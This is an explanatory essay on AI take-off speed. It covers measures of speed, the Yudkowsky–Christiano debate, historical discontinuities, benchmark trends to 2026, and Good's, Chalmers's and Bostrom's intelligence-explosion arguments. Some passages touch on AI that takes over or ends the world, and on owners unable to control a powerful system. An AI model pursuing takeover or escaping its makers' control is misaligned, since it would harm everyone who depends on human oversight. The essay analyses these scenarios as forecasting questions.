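# Take-off speed: whether a rapid transition would follow the emergence of strong AI

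## What do strong AI, take-off and singularity mean?

*Take-off* is the hypothetical transition from AI that roughly matches human experts to AI that far exceeds them. The mathematician I. J. Good described the possibility in the 1960s. AI researchers, economists and philosophers still disagree about whether it would happen at all, whether it would take days, years or generations, and whether it would be abrupt enough to be called a *singularity*.

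The length of a take-off matters for practical reasons. Tom Davidson, who studied the question for a philanthropic funder, lists several in his *Takeoff speeds report*. Other things equal, a faster take-off leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It gives safety researchers less time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also gives the technology less time to spread, so fewer organisations hold it and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive lead.

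### Strong AI and superintelligence

*Strong AI* is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work a human expert can. Many authors use "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean the same thing or something close to it. (The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a different claim, that a suitably programmed computer has a mind.) Intellectual work includes more than office work. Davidson counts any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that goes on in the worker's head, so a plumber does intellectual work when looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do with the wrench. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

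Neither milestone has a precise definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by its authors, collects competing definitions of AGI. They differ on whether AI must match a typical worker or the best professionals, and on whether the test is a system's abilities or its economic effects. Forecast dates depend heavily on the definition used. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

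So the same forecaster can give very different "take-off lengths" depending on the start and end points used. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, guessed at less than a year from AGI to superintelligence, about three years from AI that could automate a fifth of intellectual work to AI that could automate all of it, and about ten years for businesses and governments to actually hand over that work. Using the survey's two medians as the start and end points gives 69 years.

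Davidson distinguishes *capabilities take-off*, the speed at which AI itself improves, from *impact take-off*, the speed at which its effects on the world grow. Either can be fast while the other is slow. Regulators might keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades, or a long period of slow adoption might end suddenly once the systems are good enough to overcome the obstacles to their use.

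*Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a weaker version of it in mind. Measuring take-off from a weaker system makes their predicted take-off longer, even if they and their critics agree about when superintelligence will arrive.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The oldest common use of "singularity" in AI concerns prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the name to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "a point where our models must be discarded". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, reported that fellow writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully were running into "an opaque wall across the future". He argued by analogy that we are poorly placed to describe a world run by minds as far beyond ours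 as ours are beyond other animals'. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also expected a runaway faster than any earlier technical revolution, but prediction could fail in the same way after a gradual rise in intelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), uses "singularity" to mean something closer to sustained acceleration, a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He places this period around 2045 by extrapolating long-running exponential trends, above all in computing. Vinge quotes an earlier use of the word in this sense, from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a 1950s conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of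 the race". Vinge notes that von Neumann appears to have meant ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds.

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Some models of economic growth or AI progress have a *finite-time singularity*, meaning the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a specific date. Real output and intelligence will not become infinite, so the model must have stopped describing the world by that date.

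These senses do not imply one another. For instance, Kurzweil's exponential trends never reach infinity, however long they continue.

### Doubling times

The *doubling time* of a quantity is how long it takes to double. An economy that grows by 3% a year has a doubling time of about 23 years; at 19% a year it is about four years. Growth is *exponential* when the doubling time stays the same, and *faster than exponential* when each doubling takes less time than the last. The table compares two invented quantities that both start at 1 and take four years to double for the first time. One continues to double every four years, while each doubling of the other takes half as long as the one before.

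| Size reached | Exponential growth: year | Faster-than-exponential growth: year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 12 | 7 |
| 16 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 20 | 7.75 |
| 1,024 | 40 | 7.99 |

For the first four years, an observer could not tell the two quantities apart by their doublings. The second quantity's doubling times, 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on, add up to 8 years. It therefore passes every finite size before year 8, which is a finite-time singularity. Not all faster-than-exponential growth has such a singularity. If the doublings took 4 years, then 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, growth would keep speeding up, but the total time would increase without limit, so the quantity would be finite at every date.

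Economic history contains a long stretch of faster-than-exponential growth. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists the doublings of world output since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next four took roughly 600, 200, 100 and 40. By 1975 the doubling time had fallen to 15 years. The shortening then stopped, and the following doubling took about 20 years. The early figures are rough estimates, but the general pattern does not depend on one data set. Davidson finds the same fall in doubling times, and the same recent halt, in figures from the researcher David Roodman.

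### Ways of measuring speed

The simplest measure of take-off speed is clock time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted take-offs into three classes by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Later writers use these words more loosely. Davidson, for example, calls a one-month take-off fast, though it is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Much of the current argument is between people who expect a few months and people who expect several years, both of which are moderate by Bostrom's definition.

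Christiano proposed a test in 2018 that avoids the question of what counts as superintelligence. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Christiano expected a slow take-off, and so predicted an upheaval larger than the industrial revolution.

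Davidson restates the test as the ratio of one doubling time to the next. If successive doublings took 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He counts ratios of 4 or more as fast and of 2 or less as slow. No doubling since 1100 has been fast by this standard. The four between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of about 2 to 3, and every later ratio has been below 2. Kokotajlo, who searched for precedents on behalf of the research group AI Impacts, found that the best candidate for a ratio above 4 was around 9000 BC, when farming began. He probably found a real precedent, but the records from that time are sparse. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 comes close but does not qualify, because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200.

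World output is an attractive measure because statisticians already track it and it correlates with military power and technical progress. But it can miss a take-off. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about the test, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects world output to stay close to its usual trend until an AI abruptly ends the world. If he is right, the economy would give no warning, and the test's result would come too late to be useful. Davidson also treats output as a lagging indicator and prefers to track capabilities directly.

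His main measure is the time between when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily take over all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and reorganisation would be profitable and would take less than a year for an organisation that gave it priority. There must also be enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does those tasks. The measure is of capabilities, so it doesn't depend on whether AI has actually replaced anyone.

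Nobody can observe such a percentage directly today, as Davidson acknowledges, so researchers follow quantities that they can measure or estimate. A model's *time horizon*, as the evaluation group METR measures it, is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability or output a unit of computing yields, apart from gains due to better hardware. In an illustration that Open Philanthropy published with Davidson's work, one calculation with 2025 software might do as much as ten with 2020 software.

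Planned Obsolescence instead measures progress in physical technology, by how many years' worth of advances, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all their scientists' thinking. On a classic fast view, improvement inside the computers takes months, and centuries' worth of physical inventions then follow within months, weeks or even days. On a slow view, the acceleration depends on factories and laboratories, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many sceptics expect the rate of progress to rise only modestly or not at all, and so expect no take-off.

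### One trajectory, several verdicts

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in year 0 but doesn't reach 100% until the end of year 12. Superintelligence follows six months later. Meanwhile, regulation and old habits keep most AI out of the economy, and world output grows by 3% a year through year 12. Once those barriers fall, output grows by 10% in year 13, 30% in year 14 and 100% in year 15. Physical technology advances as much in year 13 as it used to in three years, in year 14 as much as in five, and in year 15 as much as in ten.

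| Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: strong AI to superintelligence | 6 months | Moderate |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 12 years | Slow |
| Christiano: four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling? | No; output rose only 52% in years 11 to 14 | Fast |
| Years of physical progress per calendar year | 3, then 5, then 10 | Slow |

Every row describes the same events, so two people could agree on everything that happens and still disagree about whether the take-off is slow or fast. Technology could plausibly advance slowly and still produce a fast rise in output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the part of the economy that AI drives may grow much faster than the rest for years while it is still too small to affect the total. World output would then hardly change until AI was close to transforming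 it, and would rise sharply when it did.

### Speed and discontinuity

A *discontinuity* is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress can be fast without one, though people often confuse the two because a sudden leap to superintelligence would be both fast and discontinuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is hardly higher than the one a millimetre away. Similarly, in the faster-than-exponential column of the table of doublings, the quantity grows from 8 to 1,024 in less than a year without skipping any size in between. Progress can also be discontinuous but slow overall. One breakthrough might deliver ten years of progress overnight, but if researchers then went back to their old pace, superintelligence could still be a long way off.

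Whether AI progress is continuous also depends on which quantity is measured. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor. It was built gradually, and an hour before the pile went critical it was already almost critical, but earlier piles had produced hardly any net power. A forecaster who says that AI will advance smoothly has to say whether they mean the design of the systems, their ability at particular tasks or their effect on the world, because a small change in design might have a very large effect on the world.

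## Would strong AI arrive in a sudden jump or by a continuous climb?

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question in blog posts in 2008. Hanson expected AI to change the world much as farming and industry had. He pictured many people inventing and improving technologies over decades or centuries, building on one another's inventions, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could find a design good enough to improve itself, and that its AI might then go from below human level to far above it in weeks or hours. In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he recast the dispute as a question about returns, meaning how much extra ability a given investment in better minds would produce. Human evolution was an important part of his evidence.

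Christiano argued for a continuous climb in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He claimed that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because many people are looking for improvements and can profit from finding them early. He also claimed that the slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much. In a 2021 debate with Christiano about the essay, Yudkowsky granted that a technology nearly always has some precursor, but objected that the precursor can contain 95% of the technology and have far less than 10% of its effect. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, and which currency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions.

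### A missing insight

Strong AI might depend on an idea nobody has had yet. If so, AI would remain limited without that idea, however much money went into it, and the first team to find it would leap ahead. Yudkowsky's examples from recent AI include the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected. He suspects the decisive advantage may be knowing how to combine many small ideas that other groups have only separately.

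Christiano replied that such leaps happen all the time within individual projects but rarely at the leading edge of a field, where people have already taken the easy gains. He thinks past AI applications depended relatively little on key insights. He does expect leaps where nobody has spent much money. He sees AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as an example, because a large laboratory had entered a field that individual programmers had led until then, but he put the jump at only a few years' worth of progress. Yudkowsky sees AlphaGo as evidence against Christiano's view, since it contained very little that was new and still broke the trend in Go.

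*Foom and Doom 1*, a more recent essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that defenders of the smooth view must show that something slow to remove is limiting the pace of progress. They can reasonably say that finding any one ingredient would not produce a leap, because something else would then become the limit, but they can't say this of every ingredient at once. In 2021, Christiano suggested one such limit, the supply of skilled labour. He expected companies to invest so heavily that this supply, which can't grow quickly, would become the main constraint.

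### A threshold of generality

Another argument for a sudden jump is that generality, the capacity to learn and reason about almost anything, has a threshold. A system below it would be useful only in the areas its designers had prepared it for, while one above it could keep learning by itself. A small improvement that carried AI across the threshold would therefore make an enormous difference.

Christiano answered that designers care about usefulness, so if generality is useful, they would seek it early and accept higher costs or lower speeds to get it. The first general systems would therefore be weak in other ways, and would become general long before they could transform the world. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but thought it proved too little. A weak general system might not stay weak for long if its makers gave it a hundred times more computing power. It might also start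 with strengths that our ancestors lacked when they became general thinkers, such as exact arithmetic, skilled programming and access to its own code.

The strongest evidence for such a threshold comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours and has most of the same structures, yet chimpanzees have never built even part of a spaceship. Natural selection adds only a limited number of genes at a time, so Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a design can open up a huge range of new abilities at once. Our ancestors' brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, but the same kind of brain can also do nuclear physics.

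Christiano's explanation is that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and a trait that is not selected for can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so he expects it to rise more evenly. Yudkowsky objected that this gives a reason why AI *might* go differently and then treats smooth progress as the default. In his 2013 paper, he had tried to infer from the evolutionary record how much ability a small change in design could yield, and he complained that Christiano offered no comparable estimate for AI. He did concede one important difference. *Gradient descent*, the standard method of training neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce their errors, can store huge numbers of shallow patterns. It might therefore produce AI that is useful in many areas without first finding whatever made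 humans so general.

The comparison shows that a small change in design can have a very large effect. But it is a single case, and it is little evidence of how likely AI developers are to make such a change before weaker systems become valuable.

### An overhang

An *overhang* is a stock of unused hardware or data that a new method can suddenly exploit. Evolution took millions of years to enlarge the human brain, but Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone with a working artificial brain can make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many processors. The first version might look modest, and the enlarged one could follow as soon as its makers connected the extra processors.

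This argument holds only if the extra processors are available and make a large difference. A critic who replied to *Foom and Doom 1* guesses that, for an AI at the level of top human experts, ten times more computing power would add about 1.2 standard deviations of ability, as measured by the variation among people. The critic counts an AI as strongly superhuman at about three standard deviations above the best human. If so, a hundredfold increase would take an AI from the level of the best human to about 2.4 standard deviations above it, most of the way to strongly superhuman. A large enough overhang could therefore matter a great deal even if returns to computing power are modest.

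Christiano doubts that AI would advance in a sudden jump, because he expects people to profit from weaker systems first. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and earn extraordinary profits for six months. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was assuming the point in dispute, that half the money buys something like half the result. He also thought that the owners of the earlier system might be unable to control it well enough to profit from it, or that regulations might keep it off the market.

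Christiano's view depended on steady investment. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's position if companies that had spent $100 billion on research in total then spent $1 trillion in a single year, because that increase could produce a sudden jump in results.

### How often technologies have jumped

Both men appealed to history, and Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, is the most systematic attempt to find out how common such exceptions are. The researchers measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years that had actually passed. In their example, a technology stands at 600 and improves by 2 units a year. Five years later, someone reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old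 rate but took 5, so it counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

One study of 38 trends classed a jump as substantial if it exceeded ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it exceeded a hundred.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with at least one jump of more than 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with at least one jump of more than 100 years | 15 |
| Jumps of more than 10 years | 88 |
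| Jumps of more than 100 years | 39 |
| Jumps of more than 100 years that clearly broke a well-formed trend | 14 |

Ten events account for those last fourteen jumps, since one event can break several trends. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed more than 2,000 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

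These numbers overstate how often technologies jump, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on LessWrong, reports a quicker check of 50 technologies that found 12 apparent big jumps. Its guess is that about a third of these would survive closer study, or 4 of the 50, and that even this might be too high. Large jumps are uncommon, but not so rare that a forecaster could dismiss one in AI.

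Whether a technology counts as a sudden jump in the study also depends on the measure and the trend line chosen. Nuclear weapons were a vast leap in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear leap in energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if the earlier growth in ship size was exponential, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if growth was already speeding up.

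Two of the case studies come from AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program in one long-running ranking never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. Accuracy in a well-known image-recognition contest also didn't jump by that much in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won and set off the modern boom in AI, but the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. AI moves so quickly, however, that a much smaller jump could be important.

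### The record since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to look for smaller jumps. The table lists some of the models that have set records on the index, and GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. The scores come from several editions of Epoch's data, which differ slightly.

| Model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
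| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress became 90% faster in April 2024. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, puts the rates at about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. A later Epoch AI analysis finds linear progress of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models that don't reason this way have improved by only 6 points a year.

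Christiano's view allows for an acceleration, which is a change in the slope of progress rather than a sudden change in its level. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 to expect a fairly rapid change in the rate of progress once AI's own contribution became comparable with that of humans, though Epoch links the 2024 change to new training methods. The break in the data may also look sharper than it was. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* warns that the method assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more gradual. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted held-out results. Two separate straight lines did best for three of the measures.

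The arrival of those reasoning models is the clearest candidate for a jump in level. In one edition of Epoch's data, the frontier rose from 130.0 just before September 2024 to 135.9 after their release, a step of 5.9 points. Dividing that step by the number of points AI used to gain in a year converts it into years of earlier progress, but the result depends on which earlier rate one chooses.

| Rate used as the baseline | Points a year | What the step is worth |
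|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release to just before the step | 2.8 | 2.1 years |
| Models without reasoning | 6 | 1 year |
| Frontier before April 2024 | 8 | 9 months |
| Frontier after April 2024 | 15 | 5 months |

Epoch's rate of 8 points a year is probably the fairest baseline. The lowest rate starts from GPT-4, which was exceptionally good for its date, so the following 18 months look slow. The highest rate includes the step it is supposed to measure. AI Impacts would also subtract the time since the previous record, which would make every answer smaller. The scores are also uncertain, since Epoch's 90% confidence interval for o1-mini is about five points wide, almost as large as the step. When OpenAI released the full o1 in December, the frontier rose by about another six points, and the two steps together equalled about a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

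The largest recent step was far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but almost no step could have reached it. At 8 points a year, ten years of progress is 80 points, and the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is about 41. Even an overnight jump from one to the other would have counted as only about five years of progress.

Time horizons show a similar pattern. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that the best models' 50% time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Growth has sped up without an obvious jump. However, METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest models had reached that limit by spring 2026, so a jump beyond it could go unnoticed.

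### A steep rise on a single test

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks more like a jump. The test is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules an AI has to work out for itself. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores are comparable because each model used the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test.

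Over roughly the same period, the ECI frontier rose at about 16 points a year, close to its usual rate. Much of the difference between the two measures arises because designers of new benchmarks often choose tasks that current AI fails. The early models then all score near zero, and the scores don't show how close each came to succeeding. *General capability*, a forum post on the difficulty of measuring AI progress, argues more broadly that a small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a very large gain in ability, or the reverse.

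Converting the scores to odds roughly corrects for this. A score of 0.5% means odds of about 1 to 199, 30.2% means about 1 to 2.3, and 62.7% means about 1.7 to 1. The odds roughly tripled every month, both from March to July and from July to September. Three results are too few to establish a trend, and the score isn't strictly a probability of success. But the results are consistent with a fast, steady climb that looked like a leap because it began near the bottom of the scale.

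Another result from September is more favourable to Yudkowsky, whose argument depends on small technical changes having large effects. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same test with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Changing only the software around the model took it from solving many of the puzzles to solving practically all of them, a modest example of the kind of effect Yudkowsky describes.

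### The one bet they made

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried for some time to find a bet on which their views differed, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano said a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast take-off from 30% to 50%.

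In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to a comment on Christiano's post, he confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

The result is weak evidence about jumps. Yudkowsky had given the event about twice the probability that Christiano had, so it should at most double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, and Christiano thought a smaller update would be reasonable. Christiano had also warned beforehand that the contest would provide little evidence about continuity in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated mathematics and there was hardly any trend to break. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had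 solved. Christiano had clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but this does not show that he was wrong to expect smooth progress.

### Smooth progress up to strong AI, and afterwards

The evidence since 2023 fits a continuous climb better than a sudden jump, at least on broad measures. But that evidence comes from systems weaker than strong AI, and even a smooth trend can lead into a very different period.

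In Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear reactor, the reaction depends on the *multiplication factor*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At a factor of 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. However gradually an engineer raised the factor from one value to the other, the reaction would still change from dying out to exploding. AI that helps to make better AI might pass a similar threshold. Christiano had written that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but thought the gap might be a month or even an hour.

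Christiano replied that AI would take over from human researchers when it could improve AI about as fast as they could. If human-led research doubles AI's abilities every year, AI-led research should overtake it when it also takes about a year to double them. The next doublings might take six months and then three. He saw no reason why AI should remain useless for research until it could double its abilities in ten seconds. This is a continuous climb but also a take-off, and the later doublings could be very short.

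Past trends also depended on human researchers. If Christiano is right that the supply of skilled labour limits how fast a well-funded field can move, that would help explain why AI has progressed so evenly, because nobody can train ten times as many good researchers in a year. Strong AI could do those researchers' work, and its owners could run as many copies as their hardware allowed, so a limited supply of researchers would no longer keep progress smooth.

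## Why might strong AI lead quickly to something far more capable?

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

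Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it doesn't explain how strong AI would lead to superintelligence. It also requires the process to repeat, with one system building a second, which builds a third, and so on. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this repetition implicit. Even with repetition, an explosion isn't guaranteed, because each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to find.

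### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
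2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers thinks unwillingness or prevention is the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen.

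In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The argument therefore allows several decades between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is a slow take-off on Bostrom's scale. Chalmers also considers "within years" reasonable for "soon after", but that requires a further assumption, such as that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

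He gives two reasons to expect human-level AI at all. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. An opponent could resist both arguments by claiming that the brain relies on something no machine can reproduce, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

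The step from AI to AI+ (AI above human level) depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy is still only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The premise that an extendible method will produce the first human-level AI looks stronger now than it did in 2010, because today's leading systems all come from machine learning.

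### Proportionate gains

The step from AI+ to AI++ is the intelligence explosion. Suppose people build a system somewhat more intelligent than themselves. If that system can build another that is more intelligent by at least the same ratio, and its successors can do the same, enough repetitions will reach any level of intelligence. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

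How far AI systems can advance by designing their successors depends on whether the gains hold steady from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original system. But if returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

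Chalmers's argument requires only that one kind of AI system follow the thesis for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Even if the thesis holds, it doesn't determine what Ord calls the *generation time*, the time the feedback loop takes to get from an AI system to its improved successor. At one year per generation, a hundredfold gain in steps of 10% takes 49 years, and at one month per generation it takes about four years.

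Faster hardware could shorten the time each generation of AI needs to design the next. Chalmers describes a *speed explosion*, in which each generation designs processors twice as fast as its own, so the next generation does its design work in half the time. If the first generation takes two years, all the later ones together take only two more. He also imagines each generation being 10% more intelligent than the last. At that rate, a hundredfold gain in intelligence would require processors more than 500 trillion times faster than the originals. The speed-up would almost certainly reach physical limits long before then, so intelligence would have to increase by more with each generation or take longer to grow.

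In support of proportionality, Chalmers suggests that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, which suggests that intelligence and design ability differ. Turing also didn't pass his design ability on to his computers, which couldn't design anything.

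Thorstad is right that the example can't support dozens of generations of proportionate gains. Chalmers himself had named the thesis as perhaps the most promising point to attack. In a reply also titled *The Singularity*, he answered 26 papers about his article and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom treats the same problem as a contest between effort and difficulty. In *Superintelligence*, he writes:

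rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate at which a system's intelligence grows can be modelled as *optimisation power* divided by *recalcitrance*. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Strong AI would increase optimisation power because it would add its own effort to that of human researchers.

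If AI does all the design work and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, the pace of growth depends on recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of intelligence gained. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last because there are twice as many units to gain, but the system also supplies effort twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, intelligence grows at a constant rate and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

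Bostrom's best-known example belongs to this last case. It assumes that human researchers, working at a constant level, would double the system's intelligence every 18 months by themselves, and that the AI starts out contributing as much as they do and contributes more as it improves. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold shortly before the 18-month mark, and becomes infinite at 18 months. But constant human effort can keep doubling intelligence only if recalcitrance halves with each doubling, so the example assumes that progress gets easier, in this sense, at every level of intelligence.

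Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that the AI would be easy to improve. If the first human-level AI were a simulated brain, its makers might quickly find ways to simplify the simulation so that it ran faster, or they might simulate the brains of other talented people. An AI that had read little could also improve by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible, but argues that nearly every new technology has some quick early improvements, and that an AI could get the benefit of reading the library only once. Bostrom also concedes that improvements to simulated brains might soon bring diminishing returns.

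The ratio helps frame the question but can't settle it, because it is compatible with an explosion, steady growth or stagnation, depending on how recalcitrance changes as AI improves.

### Could the growth last?

Thorstad mainly disputes the assumption that growth would stay fast while intelligence increased by several orders of magnitude. World population shows how such an assumption can fail. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model published in 1960 projected that this accelerating trend would lead to an infinite population in 2026, but growth slowed. Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence, which its defenders haven't provided.

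Economic history makes an explosion seem less extraordinary. World output grew faster than exponentially for most of the last two thousand years, and many economists explain this by a similar feedback loop, in which more people had more ideas and better technology then supported more people. The loop weakened when people stopped having more children as they grew richer, and AI that can do research might restore it. Sceptics can answer that the record may show a few separate shifts to faster growth, with steady growth in between, rather than continuous acceleration. Either way, growth sped up over centuries, so this history is weak evidence for an explosion within months.

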